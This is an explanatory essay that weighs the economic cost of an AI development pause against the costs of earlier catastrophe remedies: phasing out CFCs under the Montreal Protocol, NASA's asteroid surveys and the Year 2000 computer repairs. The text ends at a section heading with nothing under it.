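# The economic cost of restraining AI compared with the cost of past catastrophe remedies

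## What it means for a catastrophe remedy to be cheap or expensive

Societies have several times paid to prevent a catastrophe, and the three remedies described here cost little relative to the economies that paid for them. From the late 1980s, governments phased out the industrial chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which filters out most of the sun's ultraviolet light. Astronomers have catalogued asteroids that could strike the Earth. In the years before 2000, companies and governments repaired computer programs that stored the year as two digits and might have failed when the century turned.

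Some researchers and company heads believe that more capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems could do catastrophic harm, and some of them call for restraint, meaning any deliberate limit on developing or using a technology, from safety rules to a ban. One much-debated proposal is a pause, a temporary halt to training models more capable than today's best, during which people would keep using existing models. A common reply is that earlier remedies were cheap because they replaced or repaired something, so they offer little guidance on AI, where restraint would mean going without something that people want and that investors expect to be worth a great deal.

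### Who makes the claim

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is the usual example of a cheap remedy. On its 37th anniversary, Tom Dlal praised it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good efficiently, as one of the greatest examples of international cooperation. A reader replied that ozone depletion had been "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" because a few firms dominated the industry, ran very few plants, and could easily switch to other chemicals. The reader thought the treaty a misleading precedent for climate change, biosecurity and AI. Someone answered that AI is also concentrated, with only a handful of companies training the most capable models, and that governments could halt those companies for a while without much difficulty. If that is right, the argument against the precedent depends only on the ozone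 industry having had substitutes. Concentration makes a restraint easy to enforce, but a restraint is cheap when another product can do the same job at a similar cost.

Hope (2014), in *Why we may never get a Montreal protocol for climate change*, noted that negotiators could point to substitutes for the ozone-destroying chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), whereas nothing replaces fossil fuels so simply. Hugh Dyer, a political scientist at Leeds, told Hope that governments could act on ozone with "limited costs and limited complications". Hannes Stephan of the University of Stirling added that the sums were much smaller than in climate talks, but that the Montreal Protocol still took considerable negotiating skill.

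Ronald Reagan was pleased to sign the ratification of the Montreal Protocol on ozone, but George W. Bush opposed the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases because, he wrote, it would seriously harm the American economy. The law professor Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributed the contrast largely to the costs and benefits Americans expected from each treaty. On this reading, a remedy's perceived cost to the country paying for it largely determines whether the remedy happens. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, attributes the ozone treaty's success not only to cost but also to scientific agreement on the risk, the existence of alternatives, and financial help from richer countries to poorer ones.

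The best-known statement about the money at stake in AI comes from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, he called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation can hardly impose any restraint on it. He put the money to be made at trillions of dollars a year, and complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even modest proposals such as controls on chip exports. He judged that stopping AI, or slowing it substantially, was untenable. The business news site Quartz remarked that Amodei was describing a gold rush he was helping to lead. His position helps him know how hard the industry would resist restraint, but it also makes him unreliable on whether society would lose by it.

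Other commentators go further and argue that no industry societies have curbed had comparable money behind it. Defenders of restraint reply that biotechnology, nuclear power and fossil fuels also had rich backers.

### Three different costs

Dyer counts what the world gave up to save the ozone layer, while Amodei counts what companies and investors stand to lose. Arguments about AI restraint mix these two, and it helps to separate three costs.

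- **Outlay** is money that people actually spend on a remedy: new equipment, surveys, repairs.
- **Forgone benefit** is value that the economy would have produced without the restraint and does not produce with it.
- **Incumbent stake** is the revenue, invested capital, market value and jobs of those who would lose from the restraint.

These can differ widely, as in the case of a hypothetical company whose main product is a cleaning solvent. It sells $100 million of solvent a year, spends $80 million making it and keeps $20 million as profit. It also sells farmers $5 million of a seed treatment a year, of which $1 million is profit. The treatment adds $200 million a year to the value of their harvests and has no substitute on the market.

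Suppose the government bans the solvent. A rival with idle capacity makes a different solvent that cleans just as well, at a cost of $81 million a year, and sells it for $101 million. Customers spend a one-time $3 million refitting their machines. The company loses its main business and a plant that has no other use, and it goes bankrupt. Society loses the $3 million, then $1 million a year because the new solvent costs more to make. The rival now earns the $20 million in yearly profit that the company used to earn.

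Suppose instead that the government bans the seed treatment. The company loses $1 million of profit and stays in business. Society saves the $4 million a year that the treatment cost to make but loses $200 million of harvest.

| Ban on | Outlay | Forgone benefit | Incumbent stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solvent | $3 million once, then $1 million a year | None | $100 million of yearly sales, $20 million of yearly profit, the plant |
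| The seed treatment | None | $196 million a year | $5 million of yearly sales, $1 million of yearly profit |

A ban can ruin a company at almost no cost to everyone else, or cost society a great deal while hardly affecting the company. How much incumbents stand to lose helps predict who will fight a restraint and how hard, but the restraint's cost to society is the outlay plus the forgone benefit.

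A loss to one group can also be a loss to society, for example if the solvent workers never find jobs as good as the ones they lost. The cost to society also depends on who is counted as part of it. If the rival had been a foreign firm, the country that banned the solvent would have lost the $20 million of profit as well. Amodei relies on this when he argues that authoritarian countries would continue developing AI if democracies stopped, so the world would still get the technology but the countries that stopped would get less of its value. A pause in one country can therefore have a quite different cost from a pause of the same length everywhere.

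Incumbent companies can also come to support a remedy they once opposed. *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol*, another piece from the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the large CFC producers backed the phase-out only after they had found substitutes. The American chemical company DuPont then pushed for regulation because it was well placed to sell the substitutes.

For AI, the stake and the benefit could differ widely, as a calculation in one of Amodei's footnotes illustrates. He takes the value of all labour to be $60 trillion a year and imagines a company that captures a quarter of that market while charging a fifth of what human workers cost. Customers would pay the company $3 trillion for work that would have cost $15 trillion, saving $12 trillion. The company would receive this revenue whatever happened to the displaced workers, but the gain to society would depend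 on whether they found other work. If they moved to equally productive jobs, society would gain several times the company's revenue. If they found no work, the customers' savings would mostly be the workers' lost wages, and the gain to society could be close to zero.

Outlay is easier to measure than forgone benefit because accountants can record it. Nobody can observe the benefits of a technology that was never built, so they have to be estimated, often from the forecasts of people who hoped to build it. In hindsight, such a technology also tends to look as if it would have failed anyway, whether or not that is true.

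### Two yardsticks

A billion dollars was a much larger sum in 1970 than it is in 2026. The simplest correction is to divide each cost by that year's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produced, which accounts for both inflation and growth. According to the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (April 2026), world output averaged $73.8 trillion a year between 2008 and 2017 and was projected to be $126.3 trillion in 2026. A $100 billion remedy would have taken 0.14% of a year's output in that earlier decade and would take 0.08% now. If a cost recurs, each year's cost is compared with that year's GDP. Dividing a twenty-year total by a single year's GDP makes a remedy look twenty times as expensive as it is.

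These figures convert national currencies at market exchange rates. Economists also use purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries, and the IMF's projection for 2026 on that basis is $222.8 trillion. Market rates suit costs that firms pay in dollars, such as chips and aircraft. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reported in October that the Fund expected growth of 3.1% in 2026, the same rate it forecast in April, which gives no reason to change the figure much.

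Economists use present value, rather than shares of GDP, to compare costs and benefits that arrive at different times. It converts future sums into one sum today using a yearly discount rate. At a rate r, a sum X due in t years has a present value of X / (1 + r)^t. At 3%, $100 due in fifty years is worth about $23 today; at 5%, about $9. Economists disagree about the right rate, and the choice can decide an argument about the distant future before anyone looks at the evidence.

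In a published response to Sunstein, Daniel Magraw argued that the comparison of the two treaties understates how different the problems were, and he questioned whether cost-benefit analysis is reliable. His doubt matters most where the benefit is a guess, as it is with AI, and less for money that firms and governments have already spent.

### What a delay costs

A pause causes a loss by delaying AI's benefits. Let b(t) be the benefit that AI would bring in year t without a pause. It starts at zero, climbs for some years as people adopt the technology, and levels off at B a year. A pause of d years delays this whole path by d years, so the benefit in year t becomes b(t − d).

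Now add up the benefits from today to some distant year H, long after both paths have levelled off. Without the pause, the total runs from b(0) up to b(H). With the pause, the total begins with the same sequence but gets only as far as b(H − d). When one subtracts the second total from the first, everything cancels except the last d years of the path without a pause, and in each of those years the benefit is B. So:

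loss = d × B

How fast the benefit climbs makes no difference to this total. What matters is where the climb ends and how long the pause lasts.

Suppose AI would eventually raise world output by 5%, a round number chosen for illustration. Published estimates range from well below that to far above it. Using the IMF's figure for world output in 2026, the annual benefit, B, is 5% of $126.3 trillion, or about $6.3 trillion. A two-year delay then costs about $12.6 trillion, a tenth of one year's world output. Most of that loss could come after the pause. If the benefit would have grown linearly over twenty years, the delay would leave world output about 0.5% of GDP lower than it would otherwise have been for roughly two decades.

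The result changes if AI permanently adds one percentage point to yearly growth instead of adding 5% to output once. A two-year delay then leaves the world economy about 2% smaller in every later year than it would otherwise have been. For an economy of today's size, that is a loss of $2.5 trillion a year, and the total passes $12.6 trillion after about six years and keeps rising. Much of the disagreement over the cost of a pause is about whether AI raises the level of output or its rate of growth.

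Discounting, by contrast, lowers the estimated loss. With a straight twenty-year climb to $6.3 trillion a year, the two-year delay costs about $9 trillion in present value at a 3% discount rate and a little under $8 trillion at 5%. These figures hold B fixed in dollars. If AI instead adds a constant 5% to a growing economy, B grows too, which offsets discounting. When the discount rate equals the growth rate, the two cancel exactly and the loss is again d × B, with B taken at today's GDP. The IMF projects global real GDP growth of 2.6% for 2026 at market exchange rates, so the simple formula is a fair approximation for discount rates near that figure.

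It also assumes that a pause delays growth without changing its later pace. If chipmakers kept improving their products during the pause, and businesses kept learning to use the models they already had, growth afterward might be faster and the loss smaller. If research teams broke up and investors left, the loss would be larger.

### The cases

The first three remedies are cheap. Replacing CFCs is the standard example of using a substitute. Nearly all the cost of the asteroid surveys is direct spending, because astronomers are looking for a danger and no industry loses its market. The Year 2000 repairs were also direct spending, on a much larger scale, and most of the organisations that paid were protecting their own operations.

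Societies also curbed three industries with promising prospects. The American supersonic airliner lost its government funding before it carried a passenger, and a ban on sonic booms closed the routes over land, so almost all the benefits at stake were forecasts. The cost of restricting nuclear power is easier to estimate because Germany closed working reactors with measurable output. For genetically modified crops, Europe, where governments held back the technology, can be compared with the Americas, where farmers adopted it. Backers of all three industries expected large profits, which makes these cases closer to AI than refrigerants are, but they did not promise to raise output across the whole economy, as the backers of AI do.

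## Replacing CFCs under the Montreal Protocol

Three researchers working for General Motors identified CFCs as refrigerants in 1928, and the company perfected their manufacture with DuPont. The gases did not burn or explode and had very low toxicity. Over the next four decades manufacturers also used them to propel hairspray, puff up plastic foam and clean electronic parts. CFCs last for decades in the air, and in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases would drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. More ultraviolet light would then reach the ground, causing skin cancer and cataracts and damaging crops. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had been thinning sharply every spring.

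Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. They agreed to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from 1993 and 50% from 1998. They also agreed to freeze halons, related chemicals that put out fires, from about 1992. Governments then tightened the treaty several times, bringing forward the original deadlines and adding more chemicals. They added the solvents methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride in 1990, and in 1992 the pesticide methyl bromide and the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry was using as temporary replacements for CFCs. By 2017 the world had phased out 99% of the controlled chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). Stephen Andersen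 worked on replacing CFCs at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and co-chaired the treaty's technology panel, so he knows the subject first-hand and has a stake in the treaty's reputation.

### The Canadian cost estimate

Environment Canada's *Le bon choix au bon moment* (1997) gives the main estimate of the treaty's cost. It summarizes work that the Canadian government commissioned from a consulting firm for the treaty's tenth anniversary. The consultants estimated the global cost at $235 billion and the benefits, excluding health, at $459 billion.

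Environment Canada's full report, *Montreal Protocol, 1987-1997* (1997), measured costs and benefits against a world without controls, in which use of the chemicals kept growing at historical rates. The costs were the extra resources needed to replace the chemicals: new equipment, research, and any additional energy, labour and materials. The report counted these costs for every year from 1987 to 2060, by which time the ozone holes of the 1980s were expected to have closed, and converted the sums to present value in 1997 dollars at a discount rate of 5%.

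| Chemical and use | Cost to 2060, billions of 1997 dollars |
|---|---|
| CFCs in refrigeration and air conditioning | 95.4 |
| Methyl chloroform, mostly as a solvent | 47.8 |
| HCFCs in all uses | about 33 |
| CFCs as solvents | 18.7 |
| CFCs in foams | 17.9 |
| Halons | 12.6 |
| Other | 9.5 |

Of the benefits, $238 billion came from avoiding damage to fisheries, $191 billion from avoiding damage to farming, and $30 billion from longer-lasting plastic building materials. Some summaries attribute the $238 billion to the wrong industry. For example, a digest of United Nations ozone news on an Iowa State University web page lists it as avoided damage to agriculture, but Environment Canada's table and text both attribute it to fisheries.

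The consultants put no price on health because, they wrote, there is no universally accepted value for a human life. They estimated instead that by 2060 the treaty would prevent 19.1 million cases of non-melanoma skin cancer, 1.5 million melanomas, 129 million cataracts and 333,500 deaths from skin cancer.

The fisheries figure is the weakest part of the calculation, since the consultants extrapolated it to the whole world from preliminary American data. Without it, the remaining benefits come to $221 billion, slightly less than the costs, and the treaty pays for itself only if one counts the health benefits. Closing the $14 billion gap requires a value of about $42,000 for each death avoided. Most of those deaths would have come around the middle of this century, and discounting them at 5% over sixty years raises the required value to nearly $800,000. That is still well below the $3 million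 the EPA used for the value of a statistical life in its analysis of CFC rules. The value of a statistical life is what people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided.

Spread evenly over 73 years, $235 billion is $3.2 billion a year, or about 0.01% of 1997 world output, which was roughly $30 trillion. This average understates the yearly burden because the $235 billion total already discounts later costs. A constant payment with the same present value would be about $12 billion a year, or 0.04% of 1997 output. Paid all at once, the $235 billion would have been less than 1% of one year's output.

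### Forecasts of the cost

American officials expected the remedy to be cheap for their own country. In May 1987, four months before the signing, Moore (1987) estimated in a White House memorandum, *Ozone Background Paper*, that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would cost no more than $13 billion and that the benefits would be roughly a hundred times the costs. The EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) estimated a cost of $21 billion for the option closest to the treaty, a halving of CFCs and a freeze on halons. This was the present value of costs to 2075, in 1985 dollars at a 2% discount rate, and it assumed that industry would adopt replacements quickly. The EPA estimated that the strictest option, an 80% cut in American use of CFCs, would cost $24 billion to $65 billion.

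The EPA valued the benefits of the treaty-like option at about $3.6 trillion, nearly all of it from preventing skin cancer deaths among Americans born before 2075. It expected 3.7 million extra deaths in that group without controls, more than ten times the Canadian figure for the whole world. Much of the gap arises because the Canadian count stops in 2060, while some of the people in the EPA's count would live into the next century. Such choices greatly affect the size of the benefit, but it still far exceeds the cost. When the EPA raised the discount rate to 6%, the value of the cancer deaths avoided was still about twelve times the cost.

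*The High Cost Of Cool*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, gave a much higher estimate of $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade for American refrigeration and air conditioning alone. The top of that range exceeds the Canadian estimate for the same uses worldwide up to 2060. The comparison is not exact, because the Canadian figure is discounted and is largely a forecast, since most of the 73 years it covers were still in the future in 1997.

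Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, compared forecasts of the marginal cost of limiting CFCs (the cost of the last unit of reduction) with costs he inferred from later market prices. Estimates published in 1986 were far too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12, two of the most common types, and modestly too low for CFC-113, a solvent. Estimates from August 1988, about a year after the treaty, appear to have been too low.

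That mixed record is not unusual. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, reviewed 25 environmental and workplace safety rules and found that regulators had overestimated the total cost of 12 and underestimated that of 6. They attributed many of the overestimates to unforeseen inventions. The EPA's $21 billion estimate was also for a weaker treaty than the one governments eventually carried out, so subtracting it from any later total would reveal little about the EPA's accuracy.

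### Where the savings came from

Replacing CFCs would have cost much more if manufacturers had just swapped one chemical for another. In 1987 an international team of experts convened by the EPA estimated that the new refrigerants and solvents would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. But Andersen and colleagues estimate that only about 15% of former CFC uses moved to another fluorine-based chemical. For the other 85%, users changed the process, sealed in the chemicals they already had, or gave up products they did not need.

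Spray cans were the easiest case. Makers replaced CFCs with hydrocarbons, which cut the cost of propellant raw materials by as much as 80%, and Environment Canada expected the switch to save the world $5.3 billion by 2060. Hydrocarbons are flammable, so factories in cold climates had to install leak detectors and ventilation, while Mexican firms used open-air buildings where the wind carried leaks away. In electronics, AT&T developed a water-based cleaning method, and a group of companies developed a way of soldering circuit boards that left nothing to clean off. The Canadian company Nortel estimated that it saved $50 million by eliminating CFCs early. Fire safety experts found that testing and training caused 90% of halon emissions, and persuaded users to stop releasing the gas for practice.

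Some of these changes took only months. In April 1988, fifteen makers of foam food containers agreed to stop using CFCs by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*.

Some companies had already made the changes that saved money, and Mexico's aerosol industry switched largely because the alternative was cheaper. Others probably had no reason to look for a better method until the deadline, because CFCs were cheap and worked well. The published examples come disproportionately from companies proud of their results, so they are weak evidence about firms for which the change was a nuisance.

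CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration and air conditioning, which account for about 40% of the Canadian cost estimate. Car manufacturers chose a new refrigerant, HFC-134a. It is a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC), a class of chemicals that contain no chlorine and do almost no harm to ozone. Before anyone was producing it commercially, the manufacturers promised to adopt it, which gave chemical companies the confidence to build plants. Repair shops also had to stop venting old refrigerant, and within a year suppliers had sold more than $2 billion of equipment for recovering and recycling it.

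### The size of the industry

The companies that sold CFCs had much less at stake than the companies that used them. *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, a March 1988 report in the Los Angeles Times, put DuPont's CFC sales at $600 million a year, about a quarter of the world's supply, which implies world sales of about $2.4 billion. In *Du Pont*, a critical paper from Greenpeace, the head of DuPont's CFC division puts world sales at $3 billion. DuPont owned more than half of American production capacity in the mid-1970s. If it kept that share, American sales were at most about $1.2 billion a year, divided among five producers. CFCs reportedly brought DuPont about 2% of its profits.

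The Canadian estimate of the replacement programme's cost is equivalent to a steady $12 billion a year in 1997 dollars, several times the producers' yearly sales even after allowing for inflation. The cost exceeds sales partly because the estimate assumes CFC use would have kept growing and covers other chemicals too. Refrigerator factories also have to change their machinery, lubricants and training when they change gas. In the terms of the earlier example, the incumbent stake was small and the outlay was larger, though still tiny relative to the world economy, and almost nobody went without a refrigerator.

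### How DuPont changed sides

DuPont was looking into the environmental effects of CFCs before Molina and Rowland published. In 1972 it invited other manufacturers to discuss where the gases ended up, and nineteen companies later paid for at least $20 million of research. But DuPont fought the first proposals to restrict CFCs. In 1974 a DuPont vice president told Congress that the ozone theory was "purely speculative", according to the magazine Multinational Monitor (1990), and in 1975 the company took out full-page newspaper advertisements defending its product.

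Consumers turned against CFCs faster than the industry did. Some Americans boycotted CFC sprays, the household-products company SC Johnson advertised its own sprays as CFC-free, and in 1978 the US government banned non-essential uses of CFCs in aerosols. DuPont led industry opposition to further controls into the 1980s.

DuPont changed course in 1986 and began to support worldwide limits on CFC production. Montague's *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone* reported that a company spokesman attributed the change to new evidence that CFCs destroy ozone and to a 40% drop in ozone over the South Pole each winter. DuPont also had commercial reasons. The United States had already banned most CFC sprays while most of Europe had not, and an American producer facing further rules at home had good reason to want its foreign competitors under the same limits. DuPont then lobbied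 for a binding treaty and for deeper cuts than negotiators had first planned.

In March 1988 an international panel of scientists convened by NASA published new evidence of ozone loss. That month DuPont promised, without giving a date, to stop making the most damaging CFCs, saying that the treaty's 50% cut would not prevent serious harm. The treaty was already due to halve DuPont's CFC market, so the pledge gave up much less than a similar promise would have in 1974.

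### Whether the producers gained

Critics suspected that DuPont had come to support regulating CFCs because the company would profit, and AI companies face the same suspicion when they call for limits on AI. Limiting supply raises prices, and the EPA gave companies free production permits in proportion to their 1986 output. It estimated that higher prices would transfer $1.9 billion to $7.3 billion from American customers to others by 2000. Because the permits were free, the money would go to the producers. The EPA did not count these transfers as a cost of the treaty.

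The Federal Trade Commission's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988) warned that giving the permits away would be a windfall for the five American producers. The staff recommended auctioning the permits so that the government would collect the money. They said the producers' gain could be small if customers cut their purchases sharply as prices rose, or if producers had to write off plants with no other use, but they had no evidence on either point. Free permits also gave producers a reason to delay substitutes. On pessimistic assumptions about how quickly customers would learn to use less, the EPA calculated that bringing substitutes to market one year late would raise the transfers to producers by $2.7 billion.

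CFC prices rose by about 30% after the treaty, by one account. Evidence that the limits enriched DuPont is weaker. The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported in 1988 that the company's CFC profits had been 50% higher in 1987 than in 1986. But the freeze did not begin until mid-1989, so production limits cannot explain that rise. Strong demand is a likelier cause, since the EPA had noticed output growing faster than expected in both years. DuPont said it would spend most of the profits on research into alternatives.

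The critics have a better argument based on patents and new products. DuPont's CFC patents had largely expired, and it held patents on several promising substitutes. The head of its CFC division told an interviewer that governments were about to regulate away 70% of a $3 billion market and that "there is a tremendous market potential". That market was smaller than he hoped. If the 15% of uses that went to fluorine-based replacements accounted for 15% of the tonnage, and those replacements sold for three to five times the price of CFCs, producers would have recovered 45% to 75% of their former sales revenue. The new chemicals also cost more to make, so profits could have fallen further.

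DuPont stood to lose little from a phase-out and had a fair chance of gaining, which probably made it easier for the company to accept the science before its competitors did. Imperial Chemical Industries, the large British producer, remained sceptical even after governments had signed the treaty. Some sceptics claimed that chemical companies had invented the ozone problem to sell substitutes, but the same companies had paid for a decade to dispute it.

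### Where substitutes fell short

Countries phased out ozone-depleting chemicals more slowly, and with more exemptions, where replacements were expensive. Farmers injected one of these chemicals, methyl bromide, into soil to kill pests before planting, and for some crops nothing else worked as well at a similar price. Rich countries agreed to end most uses by 2005, but they could request exemptions under the treaty where growers had no feasible alternative. American strawberry growers kept using the chemical with exemptions for about another decade, and the treaty never banned its use for fumigating traded goods against pests.

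Aircraft fire extinguishers are a similar case. Richer countries stopped making halons in 1994, but the remaining stocks were so large that airlines saw no need to switch. A technical committee that advises the treaty's parties expects the aviation industry to ask for an exemption when the stocks run short.

Poorer countries needed money to take part, so in 1990 governments created the Multilateral Fund. It pays the extra costs of conversion in countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year. By 2018 it had paid for more than $3 billion of work, from refitting factories to training officials. Armstrong (1998), in *Global Benefits and Costs of the Montreal Protocol*, warns against confusing the fund's spending with the cost of the treaty. The fund's spending includes only what governments paid towards conversion in poorer countries, whereas the $235 billion covers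 everyone's costs. Andersen and colleagues complain that donors gave just enough for countries to meet their deadlines, which discouraged those that could have moved faster.

HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they trap heat, so in 2016 governments agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut their use as well. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), from the environmental institute where Andersen works, estimates that reducing HFCs will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. CFCs also trap heat, so replacing them slowed global warming too. The Canadian study did not price that benefit or the replacement of HFCs, which governments had not yet agreed to when the consultants finished their work. In 1988 the EPA listed unknown hazards from the replacement chemicals among the costs it could not estimate.

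## Asteroid surveys and the Year 2000 computer repairs

Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the asteroid surveys and the Year 2000 repairs banned nothing, so almost all of their cost was direct spending. NASA spends about a dollar a year per American on the threat from asteroids, while the Year 2000 repairs cost about $365 per American over seven years.

### What NASA spends on asteroids

Since 1998 NASA has paid for a continuous search for near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth's. The search first targeted objects at least a kilometre across, which could cause a global disaster. In 2005 Congress gave NASA until 2020 to find 90% of objects at least 140 metres across, which could devastate a region, but it provided no money for the work.

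| Fiscal year (ends 30 September) | NASA planetary defence spending, millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| 1998–2010 | 3–6 |
| 2011 | 8 |
| 2012–2013 | 20 |
| 2014–2017 | 40–60 |
| 2018 | 76 |
| 2019 | 157 |
| 2023 | 136 |
| 2026 | about 340 |

The yearly figures from 2008 to 2019 come from *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019), which compiled them from budget documents. Dreier works for the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration. The 2023 figure comes from an audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General, *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

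The 2026 figure of about $340 million, or 0.001% of a US GDP of roughly $32 trillion, is an estimate. Congress gave $300 million to NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for asteroids, although NASA had requested only $266.3 million (Kiraly, 2026, *You just saved NASA's budget*). The estimate assumes that Congress also funded the rest of the programme as requested, at about $38 million (NASA, 2025, *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement*). Congress has not settled the 2027 budget. One of its committees proposed $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor (American Geophysical Union, 2026), and a stopgap law funds NASA until 11 December (The Planetary Society, *Save NASA Science Action Hub*).

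Two spacecraft account for most of the growth. In September 2022 the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. DART's cost is usually given as about $325 million. Dreier's yearly amounts for the mission add up to $314 million, though the later ones were still projections when he compiled them.

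NEO Surveyor will cost about $1.6 billion, including operations. In 2021 NASA expected to pay $896 million to $991 million and to launch in 2026; it now plans to launch by June 2028. The auditors blame unstable funding for much of the increase. For example, NASA had projected that the project would need $174.2 million in 2023 but gave it $90 million. The delays also forced the project to renegotiate two large contracts, which added $136 million.

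Although the surveys were cheap, they received little funding at first. For five years after the 2005 law, NASA spent less than $4 million a year looking for asteroids, less than its headquarters staff spent on travel. Dreier attributes much of the later growth in funding to other political needs. From 2010 the White House wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid and first needed to find a suitable one. Congress then began paying for DART before NASA had formally proposed it. Dreier thinks this was probably because the Maryland laboratory that ran the mission was finishing another spacecraft and had no planetary mission to follow it.

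Planetary defence has met resistance within NASA because, according to the auditors, the science directorate prefers exploration to practical work. It competes with missions to Mars and the outer planets for money from the same budget. As of May 2025, one full-time civil servant ran NASA's planetary defence office. Lost planetary science may be the closest this remedy comes to a forgone benefit, although planetary defence takes only about 13% of NASA's planetary science budget.

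### What the searches found

By about 2011, astronomers had found more than 90% of the kilometre-sized objects, and NASA had spent roughly $50 million to $60 million in total. The search for the most destructive asteroids was therefore the cheapest part of the programme. None of the large objects astronomers found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

Smaller objects are fainter and far more numerous. NASA estimated that astronomers had found 24% of those at least 140 metres across by September 2014 and 45% by April 2025. The search missed its 2020 deadline by a wide margin. Telescopes on the ground cannot see objects that approach from the direction of the Sun, and dark asteroids reflect little visible light. NEO Surveyor will detect asteroids by the heat they give off. NASA requires it to find two-thirds of the potentially hazardous objects of this size within five years,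 and hopes to reach 90% in ten to twelve years.

The money spent on asteroid surveys mostly buys reassurance. In January 2025 the estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in December 2032 rose above 1%, the level at which NASA must notify the rest of the government. By February, further observations had reduced the chance to almost zero. Without the surveys, nobody would have known of the danger or been able to rule it out.

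The budget covers searching for asteroids and one deflection test, but not deflecting an asteroid that is going to hit the Earth. Judging by DART, a single small mission costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but an emergency might require several at once, a larger spacecraft, or evacuating a region. Spending has been low so far partly because astronomers have not yet found an asteroid that needs deflecting.

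### The two-digit year

In the 1950s and 1960s, programmers stored years as two digits because computer memory was expensive and the year 2000 seemed distant. The habit lasted into the early 1990s, and companies kept building new programs on top of old ones. In 1999, a program would correctly calculate the age of someone born in 1960 as 99 − 60 = 39. In 2000, it would get 00 − 60 = −60, and might then reject a pension claim, send out a false bill or stop running.

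Computer chips inside machines had a similar weakness. A chip might measure the flow through a pump by subtracting a starting time from a finishing time. If midnight on 31 December 1999 fell between the two, the chip would calculate a huge or negative interval. Having the pump switched off at midnight avoided the error, because both times would then have the same year digits. Engineers often could not tell from outside which chips kept dates, so some companies replaced whole machines and others waited to see what failed.

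Correcting a date was usually easy once a programmer had found it. Most of the expense came from searching millions of lines of code and testing the corrections, since any change could introduce a new fault. The railway company Union Pacific estimated that converting 7,000 programs, totaling 12 million lines, would take 100 people one year.

### What the repairs cost

The main American estimate comes from the US Department of Commerce. Brown and Campbell (1999), in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, put spending on Year 2000 repairs by companies, non-profit organisations and governments at about $100 billion between 1995 and 2001. They were confident that it would be at least $50 billion and thought it unlikely to exceed $150 billion.

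Two estimates of spending on Year 2000 repairs used different methods. Analysts at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, added government spending to the amounts companies had disclosed to the stock market regulator. They reached $65 billion for 1998 to 2000 and thought their method probably undercounted business spending. International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm, surveyed 1,145 North American companies and 1,043 small businesses, and estimated $114 billion over seven years. Most of the gap comes from the different periods covered, because IDC's figure for 1998 to 2000 is $66 billion.

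Both methods share a weakness because companies had to decide what counted as a Year 2000 expense. A firm that replaced an old computer in 1998 might have replaced it in 2001 anyway, and a manager who wanted new equipment had a good reason to attribute the purchase to the Year 2000 problem. That would make the estimate too high. On the other hand, IDC left out legal fees and chips in equipment other than computers. Brown and Campbell published in November 1999, so the amounts for the last two years were forecasts.

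American GDP was a little over $9 trillion at the time, so $100 billion was about 1.1% of one year's output. Spending peaked in 1998 at about 0.35% of GDP, or $31.9 billion by IDC's estimate. Brown and Campbell noted that the economy was close to full employment, so programmers who were repairing dates could not build new systems. The $100 billion already includes this cost, since it measures the labour and equipment that would otherwise have been used elsewhere.

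The best-known worldwide figure, $300 billion to $600 billion, is less reliable. It is a forecast that Gartner, a consulting firm, made years before 2000, not a count of money spent. Forecasters typically guessed how much old code was in use and multiplied it by a cost per line, a method that doesn't account for programs that owners scrapped or tools that made repairs cheaper. Gartner also sold advice to companies worried about the problem. By August 1999, after years of raising alarms, it expected January 1, 2000 to pass "somewhat unnoticed".

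World output in 1999 was about $32 trillion, so Gartner's range amounts to 0.9% to 1.9% of one year's output. The American estimate suggests that the lower end is more likely. If the United States spent $100 billion, Gartner's range implies that other countries spent $200 billion to $500 billion, or 0.9% to 2.2% of their combined output. At the top of that range, they would have spent twice as large a share as the Americans, who depended more on computers than most and had started earlier. If the rest of the world spent half the American share, the total would be about $225 billion, or 0.7% of world output.

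Even that lower sum is close to the Canadian estimate of the total cost of replacing CFCs up to 2060, and organisations spent most of it in about four years. The Year 2000 repairs cost more per year than either of the other two remedies, though people remember the problem as a false alarm.

### Whether the repairs were necessary

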